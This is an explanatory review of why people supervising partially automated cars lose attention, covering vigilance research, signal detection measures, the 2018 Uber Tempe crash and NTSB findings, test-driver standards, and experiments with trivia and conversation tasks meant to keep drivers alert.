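# Active tasks for people who supervise automated driving

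## Why people lose attention when they watch a car drive itself

A partially automated car steers itself and controls its own speed, but a person must watch the road the whole time and take over when the system makes a mistake. People do this job badly. They start out alert but then miss more hazards and react later, and much of the decline happens within the first 15 minutes. One proposed remedy is to give the person an active task, such as pressing a button when something notable happens, answering a spoken question, identifying an object ahead, rating the chance that the car will cope, or steering along with the system. Psychologists still disagree about why attention fails, and whether active tasks should work depends on the reason.

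### Who watches, and for what

SAE International, the engineering body whose scale most of the industry uses, sorts driving automation into six levels. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, a review of research on driver vigilance, summarise who does what at each level:

| Level | Name | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Steps in when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
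| 0 | No automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Person and system | Person | Person |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | Person |
| 4 | High automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System |

Partial automation means Level 2. (McWilliams and Ward use the term for Levels 1 to 3, which matters when comparing their review with other work.) At Level 1 the car keeps either its lane or its distance from the vehicle ahead. At Level 2 it does both at once, so drivers have little to do with their hands and feet but must still watch the road as closely as before. The system may also fail without warning, for example when it loses a faded lane marking or does not recognise an obstacle, and the driver has to notice the failure unaided.

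The term "supervising driver" covers two groups of people. Some own or borrow a car with a Level 2 system. Others are backup drivers, usually paid, who sit at the controls of a test vehicle and take over if its software goes wrong. A backup driver was behind the wheel when a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The developer of a test vehicle may be aiming for Level 4, but as long as the company relies on a person to catch errors, that person has much the same duty as the driver of a Level 2 car.

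As an automated driving system improves, the driver has fewer problems to catch. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one advanced system on public roads, in which drivers needed to interact with the system only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles per hour, that is once every two and a half to four hours.

### The vigilance decrement

People struggled to stay attentive while monitoring machines long before cars could drive themselves. During the Second World War, radar operators sat for long stretches watching for enemy blips, and in 1948 the British scientist Norman Mackworth published a laboratory study that simulated their job. People watched a clock-like dial whose hand moved in single steps, and reported the occasional double step. The longer they watched, the more often they missed double steps and the more slowly they responded, even though they knew what to do and wanted to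 do it well. Shorter spells of watching, breaks and feedback helped, and amphetamines helped for a while.

The longer people watch for rare events, the worse they get at detecting them. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth defined vigilance as "a psychological readiness to perceive and respond", and *From Mackworth’s clock to the open road* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016) starts from that definition. The decrement differs from ordinary tiredness at the end of a long day. McWilliams and Ward report that most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes, so a commute is long enough for it to occur.

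Many writers apply Mackworth's result directly to cars. Cabrall and his co-authors checked how far the comparison holds by looking for 18 features of the classic experiments (such as a lone watcher, rare signals, frequent distractors and a prolonged task) in 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance. Where the watching task was part of normal driving, they could confirm only 36% of the features on average, and the publications didn't specify another 46%. For tasks that experimenters had added alongside driving, they could confirm 64%. The older literature therefore gives good reason to expect a decline in attention among supervising drivers, but testing this required studies of people in automated cars.

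### Evidence from simulators and from the road

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had participants (22, by McWilliams and Ward's count) watch for roadway hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. Participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and their reactions slowed. They also rated the task as demanding and distressing.

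Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes the team's follow-up study of what makes the watching hard. Sixty licensed drivers, most about twenty years old, travelled down a straight, foggy, simulated road at 60 miles per hour. Other cars waited at the intersections. Most were clear of the road, but 5.33% stuck out 1.25 feet into the driver's lane, and the driver had to press a button on the steering wheel for each of those. Each car came out of the fog 175 feet ahead and stayed on the screen for 325 milliseconds. Half the drivers met a car every two seconds and half every four. The cars alternated between left and right for half the drivers and appeared on a random side for the others.

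Drivers caught fewer of the dangerous cars when cars came faster or when the side was unpredictable. They also caught fewer as time went on. Nearly all of the statistically reliable drop came between the first and second ten minutes, much as the older research would suggest. Between the first ten minutes and the last, detection fell by 6% in the easiest condition and by 20% in the hardest.

Those percentages are not crash risks. A dangerous car appeared every 38 to 75 seconds in this simulator, compared with one intervention every few hours on the road, and drivers responded by pressing a button instead of braking. The drivers had no phones or watches and their performance still declined, so the experiment does isolate the effect of watching the car drive itself.

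Neither experiment included manual driving, so some of the decline might have come from sitting in a simulator for 40 minutes. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2024) compared the two kinds of driving. According to the summary in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024), manual drivers' performance stayed steady over time, while drivers in the automated condition raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless cars.

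Evidence from real roads supports this. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, 2023), people drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, with the Level 2 system on and with it off, while doing a detection task. The study tracked their response times over eight consecutive periods and found that performance declined more with automation on. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and the paper attributes the differences between cars to the design of the in-car interfaces. A detection task measures spare attention rather than how well drivers avoid collisions, so this is indirect evidence about safety. It does show that the steeper decline doesn't depend on fog or student volunteers.

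Some of the lost attention is easy to trace. Eddine and her co-authors cite a study in which drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% of the time with the system on. In their own simulator experiment, 27 people made two ten-minute drives past roadside billboards carrying company logos, and then faced a memory test that nobody had warned them about. With automation on, they were more likely to have looked at the billboards and more likely to recognise the logos afterwards. Their attention had not switched off. It had gone to the advertisements. (Eyes on the road are no guarantee either, since some drivers look straight at a hazard and do not act.)

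### Too little to do, or too much?

Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but Demanding*, sort the explanations of the decrement into two camps.

Underload is the explanation most people would guess. The driver has almost nothing to do and gets bored. In one version of the theory, bodily arousal sinks because so little happens, and below a certain level people perform poorly. In another, people need some outside stimulation to keep control of their own attention, and without it they do the task mechanically. A third version stresses mind-wandering, in which the driver starts thinking about something else, such as dinner, and has less attention left for the road. Körber and colleagues (2015) argued for the underload explanation in *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, using a simulated motorway drive on which the driver's only job was to monitor the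 system.

According to the overload explanation, people lose attention because monitoring a stream of mostly irrelevant events takes continuous effort, which uses up limited mental resources faster than the watcher can restore them. People who do vigilance tasks do report high workload and stress. In the 2019 simulator experiment, drivers rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration all above the midpoint of the scale, and they were more distressed at the end of the drive than at the start.

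Greenlee's team concluded that overload was the likelier cause because more demanding watching produced worse detection, but that seems a little too strong. If watching drains a limited supply of attention, harder watching should drain it faster, and performance should fall more steeply over the drive. The averages differed in that direction (the 20% and the 6%), but with fifteen people in each condition the difference in slope was not statistically reliable. The experiment did firmly establish that people perform worse from the start when the watching is harder, but this is also compatible with boredom causing the decline. The choice of task matters too, because judging up to thirty cars a minute, each visible for a third of a second in fog, is not boring in the way that watching an empty motorway is, and experimenters who use such a busy task will tend to find overload.

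The dispute has a practical side, because the two camps give opposite advice about active tasks:

- If the driver is underloaded, an added task should help, and a task that draws the driver further into the traffic should help more than one that does not.
- If the driver is overloaded, an added task should do nothing or make things worse, and a task that needs the eyes should do the most harm, since watching for hazards already occupies them.

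In studies outside driving, adding a task has sometimes helped people stay attentive and sometimes made it harder. Mishler and Chen cite an air traffic control study in which the decline in attention disappeared when people had to click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace. They also cite laboratory work in which people watched for a rare letter while holding words or positions in memory, and there the second task made the decline worse. They suggest that the helpful tasks tended to be brief, occasional and unlikely to interfere with the main job, whereas the harmful ones ran continuously, loaded working memory and overlapped with the watching. If they are right, the timing and type of an added task matter as much as whether there is one.

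The camps may also disagree less than they seem to. McWilliams and Ward describe passive fatigue, in which keeping attention on an undemanding task depletes attention. They also describe performance as an inverted U, best at moderate demand and poor when demand is very low or very high. If so, an active task could help a driver on an empty road but hurt the same driver in heavy traffic.

### Two ways to get worse: sensitivity and criterion

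Suppose a driver reports 98% of hazards early in a drive and 90% later. The driver may now find it harder to tell hazards from harmless traffic, or may see them as well as before but want more certainty before pressing the button. The hit rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, since someone who pressed for every passing car would score 100%.

Signal detection theory separates them by using the false alarms too. Each passing car gives the driver some impression of danger, stronger or weaker. Impressions from harmless cars scatter around a low value in a bell curve, impressions from dangerous cars scatter around a higher one, and the curves overlap. The driver in effect sets a threshold and responds to anything above it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the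 point midway between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out how to compute such measures. With H for the hit rate (the share of real hazards that the driver reports) and F for the false alarm rate (the share of harmless events that the driver reports as hazards), the formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, while z(0.98) is about 2.05 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. A larger d′ means the driver is better at telling hazards from non-hazards. A c of zero means the driver leans neither way, a positive c means the driver is reluctant to call a hazard, and a negative c means the driver is inclined to call one.

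A hypothetical driver starts with H = 0.98 and F = 0.02, so d′ is 2.05 + 2.05, or about 4.1, and c is 0. Half an hour later, the same driver has H = 0.90 and F = 0.01. z(H) is now about 1.28 and z(F) about −2.33, so d′ has dropped to about 3.6 and c has risen to about 0.5. The driver has become less able to tell hazards from harmless traffic and more reluctant to report hazards. False alarms fell partly because of that reluctance, so the drop is not necessarily a sign of improvement.

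If only the threshold had moved by that amount, with d′ still at 4.1, the driver would have reported about 94% of hazards and raised false alarms on about 0.5% of harmless cars. So roughly half of the fall from 98% to 90% comes from the driver being more reluctant to report hazards, and the rest from being worse at telling them from harmless cars.

The distinction settled a doubt about the 2019 experiment. Over time, drivers had fewer hits but also fewer false alarms, as they would if they had grown more reluctant to respond. They may simply have learned to respond less often, because 10% of the cars were dangerous in the practice drive and only 5.33% in the main drive. The analysis confirmed that drivers became more reluctant to respond, but it also showed that their sensitivity fell, which the change in how often hazards appeared does not explain.

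Researchers also use the two measures as evidence of why attention lapses. According to Mishler and Chen, researchers conventionally treat lower sensitivity as a sign of depleted attention, and hence overload, and a more cautious criterion as a sign of disengagement, and hence underload. This interpretation does not follow from the mathematics. A driver deep in a daydream is disengaged, for example, but would presumably show lower sensitivity too.

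When a driver catches every hazard, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite, so researchers lower a perfect hit rate slightly. With 16 hazards in a ten-minute period, Greenlee's team replaced 100% with about 96.9%. With so few hazards, a single miss also changes the hit rate by more than six percentage points. Some experimenters, including Greenlee's team and Mishler and Chen, prefer measures that do not assume bell curves. They report A′ for sensitivity, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and B″D for the criterion, which runs from −1 to 1, where positive values indicate caution. Higher values mean the same as they do for d′ and c, but the numbers are not comparable.

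### Where active tasks stand among the remedies

Giving the driver a task is one of several possible responses to this loss of attention. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) grouped the options into six solution areas. Three raters then matched 34 publications from aviation, power plants, drones and other fields to these areas. An area earned one point each time it was a rater's first choice for a publication, and half a point each time it was the second choice.

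| Solution area | What it changes | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Skips the levels that need a human monitor | Ford and Waymo passing over mid-level automation | 3.0 |
| Reduce the role objectively | Less time, or fewer conditions, under automation | Handing control back to the person at intervals | 33.5 |
| Reduce the role subjectively | How responsible the person feels | Driver and system both applying force to the wheel | 5.5 |
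| Shape behaviour | Training, selection and rewards | Game points for cooperative driving | 23.5 |
| Support mental processes | What the person understands about the system | Clear, prominent status indicators | 34.0 |
| Use the surroundings | How information relates to the road and the task | Displays of the time gap to other vehicles | 32.0 |

The points show what researchers recommend, not what works. Even as a record of recommendations they are uncertain, because all three raters agreed on the first choice for only six of the 34 publications. That is better than chance, but not by enough to build on comfortably. Only two of the publications dealt with cars.

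The table has no separate row for active tasks. Taking turns with the system actually reduces the driver's supervising role, while steering along with it only makes that role feel smaller. A question about the traffic seems to belong under surroundings, and a rating of confidence in the system under mental processes. Trivia questions don't fit well anywhere, because they change neither the driver's role nor what the driver knows about the road. Because active tasks fall into different categories, there is reason not to expect one conclusion to hold for all of them.

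Active tasks are meant to prevent inattention, but carmakers had mostly chosen measures that respond to it. Cabrall and colleagues looked at seven Level 2 systems on sale around 2017 and found that manufacturers relied on instructions, indirect signs of attention such as force on the steering wheel, and warnings after the driver had already lapsed. Only Cadillac pointed a camera at the driver. Tesla's sequence began with a message to hold the wheel and escalated, over about 37 seconds, through beeps and a gradual loss of speed to flashing hazard lights.

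The most radical option is to abolish the supervising role. One group that Cabrall and colleagues cite filmed people using Tesla's Autopilot on the road, saw complacency and excessive trust, and concluded that people are protected only if they either drive or are out of the control loop altogether. The long record of poor human monitoring supports this position. Its three points in the survey are weak evidence against it, because the reviewers had searched for work on "keeping" attention or engagement in supervisory control, and a researcher who wants to scrap the role would seldom write under that heading. But the option is hard to adopt because partially automated cars are already on the road. Eddine and colleagues cite a forecast that 60% of new vehicles sold in 2025 would have partial automation, and test vehicles need a backup driver until their developers can show that they don't.

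## Tagging events in test vehicles, and the Tempe crash

Backup drivers have long had a second job besides watching, called tagging. When something notable happens on a test drive, someone in the car marks the moment so that engineers can find it later in the recorded data. Tagging is mainly for the engineers, so any help it gives the driver in staying attentive is a by-product. The best-documented case is Uber's test programme in Tempe, Arizona, where a car killed a pedestrian in March 2018 while its only operator, whose duties included tagging, was looking down.

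### What the operator had to do

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, set out the operator's duties in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Once the automated system was on, the operator had to:

- watch the road and the system's behaviour
- take control in an emergency
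- keep both hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal
- notice anything unusual, outside the car or in the way the system drove, and report it on a tablet.

Uber told investigators that the hovering was meant to promote vigilance as well as allow a fast takeover. The NTSB mentions no such purpose for tagging.

Uber fixed the tablet to the middle of the dashboard, over the Volvo's own infotainment screen. While the car moved, the tablet displayed the route and the car's progress along it. Tagging then went as follows:

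1. The operator noticed something worth reporting. It could be an event outside (such as a stopped school bus), an odd action by the system, or a problem with the equipment in the car.
2. As soon as possible afterwards, if it was safe, the operator entered a tag. With the car in motion, the tablet allowed only tags that took one or two touches.
3. If the operator had taken over from the system, two icons also appeared for ten seconds. "Critical" meant that the situation was potentially hazardous, and "Autonomy" that it was not. The operator pressed one if possible, and reported the takeover to a supervisor after pulling over or finishing the route.

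The system warned the operator with sounds. If it was about to switch itself off, for example at the edge of the mapped area, it sounded an alert in advance and another as it switched off if the operator had not yet taken control. After a sudden fault, it sounded an alert only as it switched off.

Tagging is brief and occasional, like the helpful tasks that Mishler and Chen described, but the driver has to look at a screen to do it. The driver also tags only when something happens, so on a quiet road there may be nothing to tag for a long time.

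### From two people to one

Until autumn 2017 Uber divided this work between two people. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and stayed ready to take over. The other, the "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and made notes on anything unexpected. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that the event tagger called out road signs, helped navigate and talked to the operations base.

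In September and October 2017 Uber merged the two jobs. The operator in the Tempe crash had started her training as a tagger and switched to working alone on 25 October. Uber described the change as an operational decision that let it run more test vehicles, and said the new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do both jobs.

The NTSB agreed that the tablet had simplified tagging, but found that the lone operator still had more to do than before and now had to look away from the road to do it. Uber had also lost a second person watching the road, whose presence had reminded the driver what the job was. Few operators would probably stream a television show beside a colleague.

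### The crash

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The Uber car, a modified Volvo XC90, was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 miles per hour. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The operator was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop that she had completed 73 times in autonomous mode.

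The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the system's data and from a camera facing the operator:

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; system classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "other" and vehicle | Looking down |
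| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path; can no longer steer around her; begins a one-second pause | Looking down |
| About 1 | Pause continues | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Pause ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
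| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes the wheel | Begins to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system had tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without identifying that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had deliberately added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the system held off emergency braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't tell the operator that the pause had begun. If full braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent a collision when the pause ended, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

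Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming its sensors worked perfectly, and the factory system avoided the collision in 17. In the actual car, only the operator could have prevented the crash once the pause began, and the only warning sounded a fifth of a second before impact.

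An attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash. The car was leaving a curve when the radar first detected Herzberg, and a driver might reasonably not have noticed her then. But the car reached the straight part of the road 3.9 seconds before impact, and the view from there was clear and lit by street lights. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding in time.

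### The tablet and the phone

The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. She also said that her personal phone was in her purse and her company phone was on the passenger seat.

Her account conflicts with the tablet's log on the first point. She had last used the tablet more than 19 minutes earlier, when the system warned that it was switching off. She took control three seconds after the warning, tagged the event and switched the system back on ten seconds later. The tablet displayed nothing that needed a response for the rest of the trip.

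The video also contradicts her account of the phone. About 15 minutes before the drive, the inward-facing camera recorded her taking a phone from a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view. Streaming records show that her account played a television show continually from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The show was *The Voice*, on Hulu, according to the police report described in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018). She was looking down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads before the crash. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the first lap.

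Her lawyers later said instead that she was only listening to the show and was checking company messages on another device, Gizmodo reported. If so, the crash would show the danger of giving drivers work messages to read. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with her earlier statement that the company phone was on the passenger seat, because the camera shows her looking at the console.

No trial tested the competing accounts. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

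### What the case supports

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system because it rarely fails. The NTSB did not list tagging among the causes, so the crash is not evidence that tagging distracted the operator.

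The crash shows that giving operators duties such as tagging does not ensure that they pay attention. The operator had passed the tests and had three weeks of training, which covered the tagging procedure, pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks and the ban on phones. Other operators broke the phone ban too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of them on video, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. There may well have been more, because Uber said it checked the videos infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation.

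However, the crash is a weak test of active tasks in general. Tagging had required nothing of the operator for 19 minutes, so we can infer little from the crash about a task that needs a response every minute or two.

She had set up the distraction in advance. The show started at 9:16, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so this was not a case of the vigilance decrement. The NTSB called her longest look away a clear example of deliberate distraction, and it also saw her prolonged distraction as typical of complacency. These findings are consistent if she had come to believe, after dozens of uneventful laps, that the car didn't need her. An active task designed to stop attention from fading may do little for a driver who has already decided not to watch, unless somebody notices that the driver isn't doing it.

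Uber could not have noticed that from the tags, because an operator who sees nothing worth tagging and an operator who isn't looking leave the same empty log. In signal detection terms, the log records hits and perhaps some false alarms but not misses, so nobody can calculate a hit rate from it. Finding the misses would require comparing the tags with video of the road, or staging events that an attentive operator ought to tag. Uber's engineers regularly reviewed footage from the outside cameras, but they did so to develop the software. Supervisors rarely watched the video of the operators. In the last quarter of 2017, this operator received a performance award, which Uber based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

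### How a screen gives cover for looking away

The tablet could still have made the phone easier to hide, although the NTSB does not make this argument. If the job includes using a screen in the middle of the dashboard, an operator who looks down may be working. A supervisor watching the video may not be able to tell which device the operator is looking at, especially if the phone is just below the tablet and out of shot. The Tempe operator said she had looked down at the tablet, and investigators needed the tablet's log to rule that out.

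A shared location also makes automatic monitoring harder. An alarm that sounds at every downward glance will go off whenever the operator tags something, but one that allows enough time to enter a tag also allows short looks at a phone. In about the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and only seven of those looks lasted three seconds or more. An alarm set at three seconds would have sounded for those seven and missed the other 16.

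This problem affects any active task that uses a screen. Somebody else could operate the screen, or the driver could respond by voice or with a button on the steering wheel. Spoken ratings of confidence in the system could also replace tags. If the driver has no reason to look at the console, a long look down is much easier to interpret.

### Recommendations and changes at Uber

None of the NTSB's six recommendations specifies what tasks companies should give operators. The NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator to require developers to submit safety reports, which were then voluntary, and to evaluate the reports, including whether they provide for adequate monitoring of operators. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts judge the applications. It asked the association of state motor vehicle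 agencies to urge other states to do the same, and Uber to finish building a formal safety management system.

Uber's internal review dealt more directly with the operator's job. The review called for research into new ways to keep operators vigilant and for a check of the tablet's design against industry practice, according to the NTSB's operations report.

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The two NTSB reports describe the main changes:

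| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | One operator | Two operators |
| Who tags | The person in the driver's seat | The person in the passenger seat |
| Checks on attention | Inward camera, with video rarely reviewed | Camera system that chimes after several seconds of looking away and alerts a supervisor |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours, with a break after at most 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
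| Volvo's emergency braking | Off during automated driving | On |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber responded to the crash by taking the active task away from the person in the driver's seat, who now had only to watch the road and take over in an emergency. That was sensible for a task that needs a screen, but people are bad at jobs that consist only of watching. Uber made all these changes together and ran the cars at much lower speeds, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to safety. Uber announced the sale of its whole self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in 2020, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

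### Test operators in 2025 and 2026

Published standards now cover much of what Uber had left to its own judgement. SAE International's original 2015 guidance on road testing largely omitted backup drivers, according to Gardner Web's *SAE updates standards for AV test drivers*. SAE revised the guidance the year after the crash.

In November 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published a more detailed best practice for test drivers. SAE International then incorporated that material into the December 2020 edition of its *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing*, which a standards catalogue lists as active.

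The best practice covers the main points on which Uber's programme had fallen short:

- **Crew size.** AVSC (2019) recommends at least two people in the car during early-stage testing, with a clear division of work. The driver's "sole responsibility" is safe operation.
- **Reporting.** The driver and co-driver talk about what should go into the trip notes, so the driver can report an event by voice without touching a screen. The co-driver may use the equipment needed to monitor the system. Conversation should keep to the safe operation of the vehicle.
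- **Shift limits.** The baseline is a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving. Companies set their own maximum hours, in line with federal rules for comparable jobs. Those rules allow truck drivers 11 hours at the wheel, far more than the four that Uber adopted.
- **Driver monitoring.** Companies should monitor and record the driver's state. If the equipment gives no warnings in real time, someone should review the recordings periodically.
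- **Phones.** The driver may not use personal devices at all, and the co-driver may not use them while the system is driving.

In its guidance, SAE also says that testers should report unexpected behaviour accurately and consistently, and that novices should work alongside experienced testers. In July 2026 SAE also issued *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification*, a procedure for certifying the skills of individual test drivers. Employers can use the certificates when hiring.

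Some states have their own rules. Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance, which the Tempe crash strongly influenced, calls for a second operator or enhanced driver training in tests above 25 miles per hour. When the NTSB published its report in late 2019, every developer testing in the state was using two people.

These documents are better evidence of what the industry expects than of what happens in the cars. The AVSC practice is voluntary, though some companies have publicly committed to this kind of work. According to AVSC announcements, Uber and Waymo joined the consortium in 2023, and the certification body TÜV SÜD audited the test-driver procedures of another developer, Argo AI, in 2021. But membership is not evidence of how many people sit in a given car.

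The advice on crew size also has a gap, because it applies to early-stage testing. A company whose system has matured can drop the second person and still follow it. Yet AVSC warns that drivers must stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer, and its main suggestion for that stage is that driver monitoring may become more important. A camera can detect a driver looking down at a phone, but it is much less useful when the driver faces the road but is thinking about something else.

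## Trivia, conversation and other tasks unrelated to the road

Drivers can answer a spoken quiz question without looking at a screen, which avoids the main problem with tagging. Quizzes, word games and similar activities are called alertness-maintaining tasks when their only purpose is to keep a driver awake and mentally active. The idea and most of the evidence come from long drives in ordinary vehicles. In experiments on such drives, the tasks often made people feel more awake and steer more steadily, at least while the task lasted. Few experiments have tested whether these tasks help a supervising driver notice a hazard.

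### How the tasks should work

The case for these tasks assumes that drivers are underloaded and that answering a question supplies some of the stimulation a monotonous drive lacks. Drivers only listen and speak, so they can keep their eyes on the road. Atchley, Chan and Gregersen note in *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness* (2014) that passive remedies such as music or an open window wear off quickly, so having to respond seems to matter.

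Talking takes attention, even if it doesn't require drivers to look away from the road. Atchley and his co-authors cite research that links phone calls at the wheel, including hands-free ones, to a fourfold increase in crash risk. But Chan and Atchley's *Potential Benefits of a Concurrent Verbal Task When Feeling Fatigued* cites studies of working truck and bus drivers in which phone conversations were associated with fewer crashes. Both findings could be right if conversation harms busy drivers' performance but helps bored drivers. Crash records can't show whether this is the case, because drivers choose when to make a call.

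*Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023) describes how a spoken trivia task runs:

1. The driver chooses one of five categories: food, films, sport, current events or general knowledge.
2. An experimenter sitting out of sight reads the next question on that category's list in a neutral tone.
3. The driver answers aloud.
4. The experimenter says "correct" or "incorrect", and the quiz continues.

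Each spell of questions in that experiment lasted ten minutes.

### Experiments with people who were steering

Drory's *Effects of rest and secondary task on simulated truck-driving task performance* (1985) tested sixty mining-truck drivers in a simulator for seven hours. Those who also had to report the odometer reading aloud from time to time drove better than the others but felt more tired. An extra half-hour of rest made drivers feel less tired but did not improve their driving. Drivers' feelings of tiredness are therefore a poor guide to their performance.

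In 2008, Oron-Gilad, Ronen and Shinar compared three tasks meant to keep drivers alert. Twelve professional truck drivers each completed five simulated drives, one with no added task, one with music and one with each of the three tasks. Trivia, which most of the drivers preferred, kept their driving from deteriorating and raised their alertness, as measured by heart-rate variability. A choice-reaction task, in which the driver picks the right response to each signal, demanded the least but left drivers sleepier. A working-memory task, in which the driver holds information in mind, slowed their driving and tired them more, and they considered it harmful.

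In a 2009 study by Gershon and colleagues, ten people each made two simulated drives of 140 minutes, one of which included a trivia game that started after an hour. The drivers' arousal and driving improved straight away, but only while they were playing.

If the effect is so short, it matters when the task starts. Atchley and Chan tested this in 2011 on a drive of about half an hour. A verbal task improved lane keeping when it started near the end of the drive, but not when it ran throughout. Atchley and his co-authors then extended the drive to 90 minutes for the 2014 experiment. Drivers heard a word, said the first word that came to mind, and heard another word after four seconds. One group did this only in the last ten minutes or so, and another did it at intervals throughout the drive. A third group listened to a radio show, and a fourth had no task.

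The main measure was the standard deviation of lane position, which is how much the car moves from side to side around its average position. The experimenters also asked drivers afterwards, without warning, which roadside billboards they remembered.

| Group | Lane wander in the last block (metres) | Billboards recalled |
|---|---|---|
| No task | 0.55 | 64% |
| Radio show | 0.46 | 49% |
| Word game throughout | 0.49 | 34% |
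| Word game only at the end | 0.38 | 64% |

When the late group started the word game, their lane wander fell from 0.51 to 0.38 metres, an effect size (Cohen's d) of 2.6, where 0.8 counts as large. Their brain waves also shifted towards a pattern that researchers associate with alertness, with an effect size of about 1.5. All four groups still felt much less engaged by the end of the drive. Questionnaire scores fell by 39 points in the group with no task and by 23 to 27 in the others, but the groups' final scores did not differ reliably.

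I would not rely on the exact size of these effects. Each group had only ten drivers, and 29 of the 69 people recruited were excluded because equipment failed or movement spoiled the brain recordings. In the last block, the late group's brain-wave measure differed reliably from the radio group's but not from the no-task group's.

The comparison between the late group and the group that played throughout is also less clear than it looks, because the group that played throughout did so for only two minutes in each block after the first. In the last block, the late group may therefore have played for longer, as well as finding the game newer. The late group's good memory for billboards isn't strong evidence that talking doesn't impair attention, because they had passed about eight-ninths of the billboards before the game began.

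Chan and Atchley's experiment used a task that demanded more memory. Twelve people each made three 90-minute drives. They listened to 20-second stories and retold them throughout one drive, only late in another, and not at all in the third. Starting the task late reduced lane wander from 1.61 to 1.34 feet, and doing it throughout gave a similar result, 1.37 feet. But drivers followed the car in front more closely when they did the task throughout, at 109 feet compared with 123 when it came late, which is a possible drawback that lane keeping doesn't measure. Both gaps are about one second at the average speed of 75 miles per hour, and neither differed reliably from the gap with no task.

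A chat with the car may be more natural than a word game. In *Stimulating Conversation*, Large, Burnett and colleagues tested a digital assistant called Vid, played by an actor in a nearby room. Twenty-three people each made two half-hour afternoon drives in a simulator, steering for themselves, with Vid on one of them. Vid offered to set reminders, found music and discussed the news. It also offered a route around congestion, so the conversation was not entirely unrelated to driving.

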